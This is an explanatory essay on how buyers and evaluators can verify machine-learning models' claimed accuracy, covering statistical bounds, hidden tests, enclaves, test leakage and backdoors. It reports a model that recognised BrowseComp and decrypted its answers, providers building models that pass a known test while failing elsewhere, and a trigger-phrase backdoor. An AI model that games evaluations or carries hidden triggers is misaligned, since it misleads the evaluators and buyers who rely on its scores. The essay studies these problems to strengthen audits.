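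| 5% | 600 | 1,600 |
| 2.5% | 2,396 | 6,400 |
| 2% | 3,745 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 14,979 | 40,000 |

Moving from the first standard to the second makes the bound on the chance of error about 75 times smaller but takes fewer than three times as many questions. Narrowing the margin from 5% to 1%, by contrast, takes 25 times as many. A buyer with a limited budget should therefore be reluctant to accept a 5% chance of error, because removing most of it takes relatively few extra questions.

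The two margins also treat chance differently. Kang and colleagues require the provider to reach the target on the test itself, with no allowance for an unlucky draw. A model with a true accuracy of exactly 95% would miss a 95% target about half the time, even though it is as good as the buyer asked for. Luck and colleagues' extra margin protects the provider of such a model but gives the buyer a weaker guarantee.

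Both groups probably ask for more questions than they need. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which a model is right about half the time, and results vary less when errors are rare. Chernoff's inequality, another standard result, takes this into account. If a model's true error is p, the probability that its measured error is a or lower, for any a below p, is at most exp(−nD), where

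D = a × ln(a/p) + (1 − a) × ln((1 − a)/(1 − p)).

For a = 7% and p = 9%, D is about 0.0026. With 10,000 questions, the probability that a model with a true error of 9% passes is at most about 4 in a trillion, compared with the bound of 7 in 10,000 from Hoeffding's inequality. The evaluator needs only about 2,800 questions to bring the probability down to 7 in 10,000. Since the provider has to prove an output for every question, using 2,800 questions instead of 10,000 saves most of the proving work.

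Even so, the remaining risk in a well-designed protocol is mostly statistical. Cryptographers often aim for a chance of failure around 2^−128, and p₁ and p₂ are far larger than that in these examples. Under Hoeffding's inequality, an evaluator with a 2% margin would need about 112,000 questions to reach that level. Few buyers would want to pay for that many, and a chance of 7 in 10,000 is small enough for most purchases.

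### Which cases the guarantee covers

The theorem applies to the population that the evaluator samples, which may not be the one the buyer cares about. Suppose the evaluator draws its 10,000 questions at random from a public archive of a million old claims. The insurer doesn't know which ones will come up, but it could submit a lookup table of the whole archive. The table would pass, and the theorem would still be correct, because the table's error over the archive is zero. But the table would be useless on next year's claims, so the evaluator has to draw from cases that the provider could not have collected beforehand, such as claims that arrive after the commitment.

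A similar problem arises with honest insurers when the mix of claims changes over time. If the evaluator samples claims from a dry summer and the winter brings storms, the measured error may no longer be a good guide, and the evaluator would need a new sample that includes the storm claims.

A low average error can also hide a group of cases on which the model always fails. Suppose 3% of claims concern floods, all of them valid, and the insurer's model denies every one. If the model gets 3% of the other claims wrong, its true error is about 5.9%, and it is almost certain to pass the check with the 7% cut-off. The insurer can do this without seeing the test because it knows that floods are rare. Kang and colleagues' buyer could notice the pattern in the answers, but the evaluator in commit-sample-prove could not.

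The evaluator can deal with this by testing flood claims separately. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't depend on population size, so a 2% margin still requires 10,000 questions, even though flood claims are a small share of the total. If the evaluator can't find that many, it has to accept a wider margin.

Luck and colleagues work out one test of this kind, for demographic parity, which compares how often a model gives a particular decision to two groups of people. The evaluator accepts if the measured gap between the two rates is at most t + 2δ, and a pass is strong evidence that the true gap is at most t + 4δ. The margins are twice as wide as before because the evaluator estimates two rates, and either can be off by δ. The chance of error is at most

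4 × exp(−2mδ²),

where m is the number of questions from the smaller group. With a 2% margin and m = 10,000, this is about 0.0013. If the smaller group makes one claim in ten, an evaluator who samples all claims at random needs about 100,000 to get that many.

The evaluator can't check some properties by drawing questions, so they don't fit the protocol. One is differential privacy, which limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one person in its training data. Existing certificates prove that the provider followed a private training procedure, but the provider chooses the training data and could include several copies of one person's record. The procedure would then protect that person less than the certificate implies. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record, so that the provider can prove it used no duplicates, but they leave the design and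 its security proof to future work.

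## The case for keeping the test hidden and running the model on the evaluator's side

In commit-sample-prove, the provider has to see every question, because it can't prove its model's answer to a question it hasn't read. So the evaluator uses up a test set on each audit. At the $2 a claim assumed earlier, 10,000 claims cost $20,000, and the insurer could train its next model on all of them. A simpler arrangement keeps the claims secret. The insurer gives the evaluator a working copy of its model, and the evaluator runs it on claims the insurer never sees and reports the score. The evaluator doesn't need a zero-knowledge proof of a score it computed itself.

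Luck and colleagues report that when companies audit one another, the auditor typically shows the provider the test data, and that the provider doesn't have to finish its model before seeing it.

### Handing over a copy as a commitment

Once the evaluator has the copy, the insurer can't change it, so the copy commits the insurer to that model without relying on a hash function. It hides the model less well than a hash would, because the evaluator can read the weights even if the public can't. A buyer who wasn't present has to trust the evaluator about what arrived and when. The evaluator can fix that by publishing a hash of the file on the day it arrives.

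The evaluator's copy of the model has to be complete. If the insurer's program sends each claim to the insurer's own server for an answer, the evaluator doesn't have the model, and the insurer can read the claims and change the model at any time. Software that learns from each claim it processes also changes during the test. An evaluator who relies on holding the copy has to cut off its network access and turn off its learning.

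Keeping the test secret also makes it less important whether the model or the test came first. Hoeffding's inequality requires only that the test questions had no influence on the model, so it also covers a provider that never learns anything about the questions, even if the evaluator collected them years earlier. The evaluator can then use the same claims for several providers. Luck and colleagues warn against reusing test data, but only if the provider learns a substantial amount of it during the audit. A single score reveals very little about 10,000 claims, although a provider that keeps resubmitting learns more each time.

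### NIST's face recognition tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, tests face recognition software from companies and universities. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, and NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) give the rules. A test goes as follows:

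1. The developer trains its model on its own images, since NIST supplies none for training.
2. It compiles the software into libraries, with the trained model inside, and runs them on a few validation images.
3. It encrypts the package, including the validation results, and sends it to NIST.
4. NIST runs the software on the same validation images and checks that the outputs are identical to the developer's.
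5. NIST times the software, runs the full test and publishes a report.

The validation images show only that the software behaves at NIST as it did at the developer's site, not how accurate it is. A developer with a poor score therefore can't easily blame a faulty installation.

The software may not adapt to the images or use anything except main memory unless NIST allows it. If NIST finds that the software has tried to open a network connection, NIST stops all of the submitting organisation's tests and deletes its reports. A developer can withdraw without leaving a record only before NIST receives the software. After that, NIST publishes the results under the organisation's name.

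The developer gets back error rates for whole datasets, groups of people and types of image, along with speed and memory use, but not the images. NIST's *FRIF TE E1N Test Plan*, for a related fingerprint test, also denies participants any data their software generates at NIST. Without that rule, a developer could write software that copies the test images into its output files, then ask for the files. NIST also accepts only one submission every four months in its main face recognition tests, partly to slow developers who tune their software to the test.

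For some of these tests, developers couldn't legally take part in commit-sample-prove, because they would need to hold the test images to prove their model's outputs on them. Grother and colleagues list child-exploitation imagery among the image types and warn developers that possessing it is illegal in most jurisdictions. Police still need to know how well the software recognises faces in such images, and NIST can measure this by running the software in-house.

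An evaluator that keeps the model can also run it on new tests later without further work from the provider, which a one-off proof doesn't allow. When NIST acquires a new dataset, it runs the two most recent submissions from each developer on it. If NIST obtained passport photographs a year after a company submitted its software, it would be testing a model the company could no longer change, which is the model-first order.

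In July 2026 NIST extended the approach to other kinds of AI. In the road map for its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), NIST (2026) invites some organisations to submit datasets that nobody else can access and others to submit models. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three opening tests, with 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), 10,000 on human genetic variants and 3,000 on recognising public safety events in images. The programme started with results from only one example model, so it is not yet clear whether many providers will hand over their weights. NIST's *AITE FAQ* says submitted models will be protected as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material. It also says readers should not expect similar performance on new data and tasks.

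### Contests that run the entrants' code

In many machine-learning contests, entrants download the test inputs and send back their model's answers, so they could label the inputs by hand and submit those labels instead. DrivenData's *Problem description* for a contest on early literacy screening prevents this by requiring entrants to submit a package containing everything the model needs, which the organiser runs on the hidden test. The package reads the test recordings and outputs, for each one, the likelihood that the child's answer was correct.

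Other organisers collect the test only after the models are fixed. The K Prize, a contest for AI coding systems on the competition platform Kaggle, took entries from 616 teams in its opening round. After the deadline, Konwinski (2025) announced in *K Prize round one closed; what's next* that the organisers would begin collecting the test set and would accept no new submissions in the meantime. Entrants had a leaderboard during the contest but had to wait about three months for the first prizes. Konwinski has offered a million dollars to the first open-source system to score above 90%, which gives entrants a strong reason to cheat, but they could not steal the final test set before the deadline because it did not exist yet.

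In a Kaggle contest run by the trading firm Optiver, entrants spent three months building models to predict how much share prices would fluctuate, according to HeroX, a site that lists such competitions. The organisers scored the models on market data from the following three months, so nobody, including the organisers, knew the correct answers when the entrants finished. The drawback is the three-month wait for the scores.

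ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation, runs a contest on visual puzzles that people can solve but that have been hard for AI systems. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the foundation's second benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, which has public training puzzles and two hidden sets of 120 puzzles each, one semi-private and one private. In the 2025 contest, the organisers used the semi-private set to score entries on the live leaderboard and used the private set only once, after entries closed. An entrant who tuned a system to the leaderboard could therefore rise on it without scoring any better on the final test.

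Under the ARC Prize rules for 2026, entrants submit their systems through Kaggle, where the software runs without internet access, and must make their code open source before they receive official private scores. The last rule makes their commitment public, so anyone can download the winning system and check that it is a real solver and not a list of answers.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private set and that the best reached 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Keeping the test hidden makes such a score credible, but luck can still affect scores on a test of 120 puzzles. If the puzzles are a random sample, Hoeffding's inequality implies at most a 5% chance that a given system's score exceeds its true accuracy by a little over 11 percentage points. The jump from 24% is far too large to be luck, but a difference of a few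 points between two finalists might well be.

### When the model stays with the provider

ARC Prize also tests commercial models, whose weights stay on the providers' own servers, so it sends the semi-private puzzles to those servers over the internet. One complete run gives the provider the whole set. The provider doesn't receive the answers, but people can solve these puzzles, so its staff could write the answers and train the next model on them.

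ARC Prize acknowledges in its testing policy that testing models on providers' servers may leak some of the test over time. It requires every provider it tests to agree not to retain the data, doesn't let models search the web, and releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. It has to trust providers to keep their agreements because it can't inspect their servers. In the Kaggle contest, entrants have no connection through which they could receive the puzzles.

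The foundation also compares scores on the public and semi-private sets. Models usually do better on public puzzles, which they may have trained on, so a shrinking gap may mean that the semi-private puzzles have leaked too. The comparison becomes less useful as models improve. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 97.5% on the first version of the benchmark for a model from the AI company Anthropic. A model at that level can score at most 2.5 percentage points higher on the public puzzles, so the gap will be small whether or not anything leaked.

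When the provider runs the model, an evaluator may be unable to keep the test hidden or tell which model answered. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic required all users of its earlier Claude Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days, and that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on those terms. When other evaluators tested the model, Anthropic's safety filters refused some prompts or passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's coding tool, a separate log recorded the switch, but the answer itself didn't show it. The evaluator Artificial Analysis found that the weaker model had handled about 8% of the tasks in its main index. An evaluator that ran a frozen copy of the model would know which model was answering.

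### A test inside a secure enclave

Suppose the insurer refuses to hand over its weights and the evaluator refuses to reveal its claims. They could both send their secrets to a sealed computer that neither controls. A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, comes close to this. It is a protected part of a processor that encrypts its memory, so that even the owner of the machine can't read what is inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use one to run a hidden test on a hidden model:

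1. The enclave loads software whose source code is public and creates a new pair of encryption keys, one public and one private.
2. The hardware produces a signed statement, called an attestation, that contains the public key and a hash of the loaded software.
3. The provider and the evaluator check the signature, and compare the hash with that of the public software. A match means that they are dealing with a real enclave running the program they agreed on.
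4. The provider uses the public key to encrypt its model and uploads it. The evaluator does the same with its test questions and the code that scores them. Only the enclave can decrypt either.
5. The enclave runs the test and produces a single overall result.
6. The hardware signs a second attestation, which ties that result to hashes of the model, the scoring code and the questions. A public log stores it.

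The log entry prevents the insurer from later claiming that a different model earned the score, and the evaluator from claiming to have used different questions. Two providers can also compare their entries to see whether their models took the same test.

The insurer also has to worry that the evaluator's scoring code, which it can't read, might leak the model's weights by encoding them in the result. If the enclave releases only a whole-number score on 500 questions, there are 501 possible results, so the score can carry less than nine bits of information. The model in Schnabl and colleagues' experiment, compressed to four bits for each of its 8 billion parameters, has weights totaling about 32 billion bits.

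That model was a version of Llama 3.1, which is openly available. Schnabl and colleagues ran it in an enclave on Amazon's cloud service, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, and compared it with the same model running on ordinary machines. The accuracy figures are for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens | Accuracy |
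|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed model in an enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Compressed model on a similar processor, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU) | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but their prices give about 48 times. The lower figure compares an ordinary processor with the GPU and excludes the enclave, which more than doubles the cost again. They expect enclaves that include a GPU to bring the overhead down to about five times.

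Even the slow version is far faster than a zero-knowledge proof. South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds to prove one token from a language model with 250,000 parameters. The enclave produced a token about every half second from a model 32,000 times as large. The machines differed, but no plausible hardware difference would account for the gap.

Compression causes a different problem. The full model didn't fit in the enclave's memory, so the attested score belongs to a compressed version. That version scored 7.5 percentage points lower than the full model did on the GPU, though some of the difference comes from other settings. Schnabl and colleagues let the enclave attest that one model is a compressed version of the other, but this doesn't show that the two perform equally well. Memory is also a problem for the largest models on GPUs, because the enclaves that Schnabl and colleagues considered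 in 2025 couldn't span more than one GPU.

Both parties also have to trust the company that makes the hardware. Anyone who obtained its signing key could sign a score for a test that never took place. Researchers have found ways to attack several kinds of enclave, for instance by inferring secrets from patterns in encrypted memory. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from different makers, so that a buyer can choose which attestation to believe. This makes a false score harder to pass off, but it also makes the model and the questions more likely to leak, because an attacker needs to break only one of the enclaves.

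### Splitting the computation between the parties

Secure multiparty computation removes the need for special hardware. It lets several parties calculate something from their combined secrets without showing them to one another. In a simple two-party version, the insurer splits each weight w into two numbers that add up to w. It picks the first at random, gives it to the evaluator and keeps the second. Neither number alone reveals anything about the weight. The evaluator splits its claims in the same way.

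To add two secret numbers, each party simply adds the shares it holds. Multiplication is harder. One standard method uses random numbers a and b and their product ab, which the parties hold as shares from a preparation stage. To multiply x by y, they reveal the differences d = x − a and e = y − b, which look random to both of them, and then use the identity

xy = ab + d × b + e × a + d × e.

Each party can calculate its share of the right-hand side from what it already has. At the end, the parties combine only their shares of the score.

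Most of the overhead is communication. If each number takes 8 bytes, each party sends 16 bytes for every multiplication. For a network with 3,600 weights that uses each weight once, each party sends about 58 kilobytes per question, or 58 megabytes for a test of 1,000 questions. A language model with 8 billion parameters does roughly 8 billion multiplications per token, so each party would send 128 gigabytes per token. The parties can avoid most of this by masking each weight once and reusing the masked value, but they still need many rounds of messages for steps such as comparing two numbers. The method is therefore realistic for a small claims model but very demanding for a large language model.

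This simple version also assumes that both sides follow the instructions. A party that alters its shares can spoil the result, and the checks that would catch this require more computation. The computation also doesn't show which model the insurer put in, so the insurer still has to publish a commitment and prove that its shares match it.

### Checking a test that nobody can see

South and colleagues object that a score on an undisclosed dataset means little, and their objection applies to all these arrangements. Suppose 5% of the evaluator's claims are labeled with the wrong decision. A perfect model would score only 95%, and no provider could find out why. If the test were public, someone would probably notice the errors.

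The evaluator can answer much of this by committing to the test set, as the buyer does in Kang and colleagues' sale. Before testing any model, it publishes a list of hashes, each computed from a question, its answer and a random string. When the evaluator retires the test, it publishes the questions, answers and random strings so that anyone can check them against the list and look for mistakes. It can't quietly drop the questions that a favoured provider got wrong, because their hashes would still be on the list.

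An independent reviewer could check the answers while the test is still in use by picking 60 entries at random and asking the evaluator to open only those. If 5% of all the answers were wrong, the chance of picking no faulty entry would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. The evaluator would then replace the opened questions or have the reviewer keep them secret.

An evaluator that has kept the models can also correct its mistakes more easily. NIST's agreement allows it to rerun earlier tests on a developer's software if errors are found. In commit-sample-prove, the evaluator would have to ask the provider for a new proof, and a provider that had done well on the faulty test might decline.

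A hash can't show that the evaluator chose the questions fairly. An evaluator who wanted to help one insurer could fill the test with the kind of claim its model handles best, then publish a valid list of hashes. The ARC Prize foundation has a policy to try to manage this risk. It accepts donations from AI companies whose models it tests, but it discloses them, gives sponsors no access to the hidden puzzles, and bars staff with a personal interest in a company from decisions about testing it. Three outside academics review the policy, but they don't check every result. These rules make favouritism riskier for the people involved, though a buyer still has to trust the foundation to follow them.

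A hash also doesn't stop an evaluator from passing the questions to a friend. The K Prize makes such a leak useless by collecting its questions only after the models are fixed. An evaluator who holds a frozen copy of each model can do the same by testing it on insurance claims collected after the freeze.

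## Can a bad model pass a test it has already seen?

A lookup table can pass a test it has already seen, but an evaluator could rule out a bare list of answers by requiring an ordinary type of model and a proof that a standard training program produced it. Luck and colleagues found that a provider who had seen the test could still cheat under those conditions, and that its model could do much worse on new cases than a lookup table that guesses.

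How much a provider can gain depends on what it knows about the test. It may know the exact questions, reworded versions of them, or only the subject and format.

### When the provider knows the exact questions

Luck and colleagues describe the problem as a game:

1. The evaluator draws a test set from the population and gives it to the provider.
2. The provider produces a model, along with the data it trained the model on.
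3. The evaluator checks the model on the test set. The game assumes a perfect check, so the provider can't fake the score.
4. The provider wins if the model passes, fails the standard over the population, and does what the provider wants.

Suppose our insurer must meet a standard of 95% accuracy but wants a model that denies more than 90% of claims. If 40% of claims are valid, such a model wrongly denies more than 30% of all claims, so its true accuracy is below 70%. It can pass only if it behaves differently on the test. Luck and colleagues prove that a provider using decision trees can always win the game, as long as a model that denies nearly everything counts as inaccurate. The winning model answers the known questions correctly and follows the provider's wishes almost everywhere else.

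They then tried this on six public datasets about people and communities, on subjects such as employment, credit and crime. In each run they set aside 30% of the records as fresh cases and used 1,000 others as the test set (500 for one small dataset). They averaged the results over ten runs. The table shows some of the results, including some from a smaller experiment with neural networks.

| Model | On the known test set | On fresh cases |
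|---|---|---|
| Decision tree built to be inaccurate | Over 99% accurate in one case | Under 30% accurate |
| Decision tree built to be unfair | Gap between the sexes close to 0 | Gap close to 1 |
| Decision tree built to deny | Close to 100% accurate, with a normal denial rate | About 60% accurate, denying nearly everyone |
| Neural network built to be inaccurate | 88.82% accurate | 69.83% accurate |

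On yes/no questions, an accuracy under 30% is worse than tossing a coin. Reversing all the model's answers would make more than 70% of them right, so the model had learned to give wrong answers. A fairness gap close to 1 means that it gave nearly all women one decision and nearly all men the other. The tree built to deny still reached 60% accuracy because "no" was the right answer in about 60% of cases, so a harmful model can have a fairly ordinary accuracy.

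A fresh test would expose the worst of these models. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a model with 30% accuracy scores 95% on 1,000 new questions is at most exp(−845). A proof of correct training would not expose such a model, because the provider ran the training program correctly, on data it had chosen knowing the test questions. Two standard statistical tests that compared the training data with the test set did not flag the forged data either.

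A provider that knows only part of the test gains less. Suppose it knows a share k of the questions, answers those perfectly, and has accuracy a on everything else. Its expected score is

k + (1 − k) × a.

To score 95%, a provider must know half the questions in advance if its model's true accuracy is 90%, and about 93% of them if its true accuracy is 30%. Luck and colleagues report that their attacks still work when the provider knows a small fraction of the test, but that can make up only a small shortfall in accuracy. Knowing a tenth of the questions raises the 90% model's expected score to 91%.

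The proof covers single decision trees. Luck and colleagues also cheated on accuracy tests on three datasets with XGBoost, a popular method that combines many trees, but have no theorem for it. They call their evidence on neural networks preliminary. The network in the table would pass a test with an 85% pass mark but fail the insurer's 95% standard. Nobody has worked out how the size of a network affects the attack.

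### Why six of nine published schemes were vulnerable

Luck and colleagues judged six of the nine certification schemes they reviewed to be at least partly vulnerable. They mainly checked whether a scheme makes the provider commit to its model, or to its training data where that matters, before it learns the test data. Most of the papers either don't specify when the provider sees the test or assume that the provider's data or model can be trusted.

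As noted earlier, the accuracy schemes of Zhang and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Wang and Hoang point to public datasets, which would make them vulnerable. In three other schemes, the provider supplies the data itself:

- **Confidential-PROFITT** certifies that a decision tree treats groups fairly on a private dataset, which the provider chooses.
- **P2NIA** also certifies fairness. The provider generates artificial records from its own data and hands them over with the model's answers. It doesn't prove that the answers came from the model, so it could simply change them.
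- **Confidential-DPproof** certifies a training procedure that protects the people in the training data. As described earlier, the provider can weaken that protection by duplicating records, and fresh questions don't help.

The remaining three schemes resist the attack. Kang and colleagues make the provider commit to a model before the test is revealed. FairProof gives each customer a certificate about their own case, and OATH checks fairness on the questions customers send to the model while it is in use. But FairProof gives no assurance before the model goes into use, and all three schemes certify only the cases they check.

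Luck and colleagues picked these papers to illustrate the field, so six out of nine is not an estimate of how common the weakness is. They were at least willing to criticise Confidential-PROFITT and Confidential-DPproof, which one of them, Nicolas Papernot, co-wrote.

### Leaked questions in language models

The insurer in the game cheats on purpose, but a language model's developer can gain a similar advantage by accident, because the huge amounts of public text used to train the model may include the tests.

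OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming tasks, in August 2024, and it became a standard measure of progress in coding. According to *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), the company stopped using it in February 2026 because the tasks had leaked into training data and some of the automatic checks that grade solutions were flawed.

A model with web access can also find the answers during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised BrowseComp, a test of how well models find obscure information online, and decrypted its answers. Answers to such tests also appear in academic papers, blog posts and discussions on the code-sharing site GitHub. Committing to the weights beforehand doesn't prevent this, because the model looks up the answers after the provider has committed.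 New questions prevent it as long as nobody has published their answers.

### When the questions are reworded

A developer could remove every exact copy of a test from its training data and still train on reworded versions of the questions. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* how this happened with Soofi S, an open language model that a German research consortium released in July 2026.

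The consortium wanted to train Soofi S on reworded practice questions from 25 standard benchmarks. Many benchmarks have separate parts for training and testing, and the consortium meant to use only the training parts. GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, has no training part. The website that hosts it gives the whole test the default label "train", and the program that assembled the practice questions relied on the labels. The consortium therefore trained Soofi S on reworded GPQA questions, in English and in machine-translated German.

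During the later phase of training, the model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question subset, rose from 32.3% to 43.4%, a gain of 22 questions. The developers were tracking the score and saw nothing odd, because it rose gradually and other scores rose too. Over the same phase, the model gained 18.3 points on the programming test HumanEval and 9 points on the science and mathematics questions in MMLU. Droste and colleagues conclude that the leak produced a slow rise that looked just like real progress.

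They did not train a second model without the leaked questions, so nobody knows how many of the 22 came from the leak. A comparison with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture, gives a rough idea. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reports that Soofi S originally appeared to beat Nemotron by 9.6 points on GPQA-Diamond. On three other tests of science and general knowledge, the difference was between −0.2 and 1.2 points. This suggests that the leak accounts for much of the GPQA-Diamond advantage, but the comparison is not conclusive because Soofi S also beat Nemotron by about 15 points on a mathematics test with no reported leak.

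A zero-knowledge proof of the 43.4% score would have been valid despite the leak. Outsiders found the leak by reading the practice questions, which the consortium had published. A consortium member told The Decoder that this showed the value of openness. That is a good argument, but it doesn't help with a provider like our insurer, which keeps its training data secret.

The consortium removed GPQA from its results and now checks each dataset against a list of approved training parts. It also searches its training data for word sequences from its tests. The approved list would have prevented this leak, but the word search could easily miss a reworded question. Ellamind, a company in the consortium, tested the model on its own private questions and confirmed the other results. A hidden test is the right kind of check, but an outside evaluator would be more convincing because some of the model's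 main developers work at Ellamind.

### Training for the format of a test

The rest of the practice questions were included on purpose and made up about 0.05% of the data in the later training phase. Droste and colleagues note that the developers of Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3, two other open models, used similar material. A provider can train this way knowing only what kind of questions to expect on the test.

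This kind of practice can raise a score without making the model better at the subject, as an error in the testing of Soofi S illustrates. In the mathematics tests, the grading software cut off each answer at the first blank line or after 1,024 tokens. Many solutions ran past these limits, so the software graded them without their final answers. Droste and colleagues stopped cutting answers at blank lines, raised the token limit to 4,096 and retested the same models on a set of 500 problems.

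| Model | Score with early cut-off | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Soofi S | 9.8% | 79.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 5.6% | 64.0% |

The models' mathematical ability was the same in both tests. Under the original settings, a developer could have gained many points by training a model to write short solutions without blank lines.

Drawing the test after the commitment doesn't stop a provider from training its model on the test's format, and that training will also improve the model's score on fresh questions in the same format. Whether this matters depends on what the buyer will use the model for. Suppose the evaluator always presents claims as one-page summaries with the relevant policy clause attached, and the insurer trains its model on thousands of such summaries. The model really does have a low error rate on them, but if customers send photographs and long emails, the buyer learns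 little from the score, and the evaluator should have drawn the test from those photographs and emails.

Practice also distorts comparisons between models. If two models understand claims equally well, the one that has practised the format will score higher. An evaluator with copies of both could train each on the same practice questions before the test. That would make the comparison fairer, but the evaluator would then be testing altered versions of the models customers will use.

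### Comparing old tests with new ones

A model that has benefited from leaked questions should lose some of its advantage on questions its developer couldn't have trained it on. Droste and colleagues report scores on two older programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP, and on LBPP, which uses new problems written to avoid leaks.

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | LBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soofi S | 73.8% | 70.2% | 31.0% |
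| Nemotron 3 Nano | 72.2% | 67.5% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 67.1% | 65.8% | 32.4% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 63.0% | 62.8% | 32.1% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 60.9% | 58.8% | 27.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 60.2% | 66.7% | 22.4% |

Every model scores much lower on LBPP, but this could happen without any leak because LBPP ("Less Basic Python Problems") is meant to be harder. The change in the models' ranking is more informative. Soofi S comes first on both older tests but fourth on LBPP, seven points behind Nemotron.

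That is only a weak reason for suspicion. LBPP has only about 160 problems, so a score must be nearly ten points above a model's true accuracy before Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of such luck to 5%. The tests may also require different skills. And LBPP has been public since 2024, so the developers of these models could have trained on it too.

New tests can also have faults. When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended another set of programming tasks, SWE-Bench Pro. Less than five months later, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), the company estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken. Even with no leak, a model that solves 80% of sound tasks and none of the broken ones would score 56% on a test with 30% broken tasks, 24 points lower than on a sound test.

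To measure the effect of leaks, an evaluator therefore needs new questions that are as sound and as difficult as the old ones. The evaluator can check this by having people who haven't seen either set attempt both. If they do equally well on the two sets and a model does much worse on the new one, leaked questions are a likely explanation.

### Inspecting the training instead

Instead of writing new questions, an evaluator could try to show that the old ones had not influenced the model in any form. A score on an old public test would then be as informative as a score on a new one. When the training data are secret, the evaluator needs a way to check them without reading them.

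Membership inference uses a model's behaviour to estimate whether it was trained on a particular record. Sharma (2026), in *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, objects that this method gives only a probability. Nobody can limit its rate of false alarms without a comparable model that was trained without the record. A zero-knowledge proof of training gives firmer evidence, but only that the provider trained the model correctly on a committed dataset. It does not show what the dataset contains.

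Sharma adds a check on the contents. The thesis concerns a bank that suspects another company of training a model on stolen customer records, but an evaluator could take the bank's place and protect a test set in the same way:

1. Before training starts, the evaluator publishes a commitment to the test questions.
2. The provider commits to its training data, trains the model, and proves that it carried out each training step correctly on those data.
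3. For each training record, the proof shows whether the record is one of the evaluator's questions, without revealing its contents.

In Sharma's experiments, the check identified all of the bank's records and never flagged a record from elsewhere. It added 4.5 milliseconds and 20 kilobytes per record, so a dataset of 30,000 records would need a little over two minutes and 600 megabytes.

However, the models were very small linear and logistic regressions with up to 23 input features. The check also finds only exact matches, so it would have missed the reworded GPQA questions. Sharma also points out that the provider makes one commitment for the proof of training and another for the check on the contents, and nothing yet proves that both cover the same data. A dishonest provider could therefore train on the test questions and submit a clean dataset for checking.

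In *ZKPROV*, Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025) link a large language model's answers to a signed dataset without proving every training step. They describe a statistical guarantee that the model could not have reached its present state without exposure to that dataset. A hospital, for instance, could use this as evidence that a model learned from its approved patient records. The guarantee does not show that the model never saw a benchmark's questions, which is what an evaluator worried about leaks needs to know.

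Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, try to certify directly that a model will do well on new cases, without a test set. They start from an observation about training. Some models fit their training data only if their weights have very precise values, and such models tend to do worse on new cases. The usual measure of this is sharpness. If L(w) is the model's error score on its training data with weights w, sharpness is the largest value of

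L(w + e) − L(w)

over all small changes e to the weights. A single measurement can miss some bad models, so Tan and colleagues make a series of small random changes and measure the sharpness after each one. They found that this predicted performance on new cases better than earlier measures did.

The certificate is also much faster to produce than a proof of the whole training process. For VGG-11, an image-recognition network, it took 89 minutes, while proving every training step would take an estimated 118,671 hours (more than 13 years). The certificate covers a quantity that tends to go with good performance, but unlike a fresh test, it doesn't give the buyer an upper limit on the true error.

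The certificate also depends on trustworthy training data. Tan and colleagues assume that somebody has authenticated the data, and they explicitly exclude providers who forge them, but the attacks of Luck and colleagues come from such providers. Genuine data can also produce a bad model. If our insurer has wrongly denied flood claims for years and trains a model on those decisions, the model may learn the pattern thoroughly. It would then agree with the insurer's new decisions as well as it did with the old ones, so the certificate could look excellent while the model went on denying valid claims.

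An independent source could prevent this by signing each claim together with the correct decision. But a source that can do that for the training data can usually also supply fresh test questions, which let the evaluator measure the error directly.

Inspection is more useful against faults that a random test would probably miss. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger. For example, the insurer's model might approve any claim that includes a certain phrase. If one claim in a million contains the phrase, a fresh test of 10,000 claims has only about a 1% chance of including one. Tan and colleagues report that their measure flagged models with backdoors even when test accuracy did not reveal the problem.

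## Repeated attempts, abandoned tests and reused questions

A fresh test exposes most bad models, but the guarantees so far are for a provider that takes only one test. In the earlier example with 10,000 claims and a margin of 2 percentage points, a bad model has at most a 0.0007 chance of passing. An insurer that commits to 100 bad models, and takes a new test with each, has up to a 7% chance of at least one pass. With 1,000 tries, the figure rises to about 50%. The insurer can then show buyers only a model that passed, without having fitted any model to its test.

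An evaluator who knows the number of tries can compensate with a moderate increase in the number of questions. To keep the chance of any false pass in 100 tries at 0.0007, the evaluator has to make the chance on each test 100 times smaller. Under Hoeffding's inequality, this takes about 15,800 questions per test instead of 10,000. The evaluator can't make this correction without knowing how many times the provider has tried.

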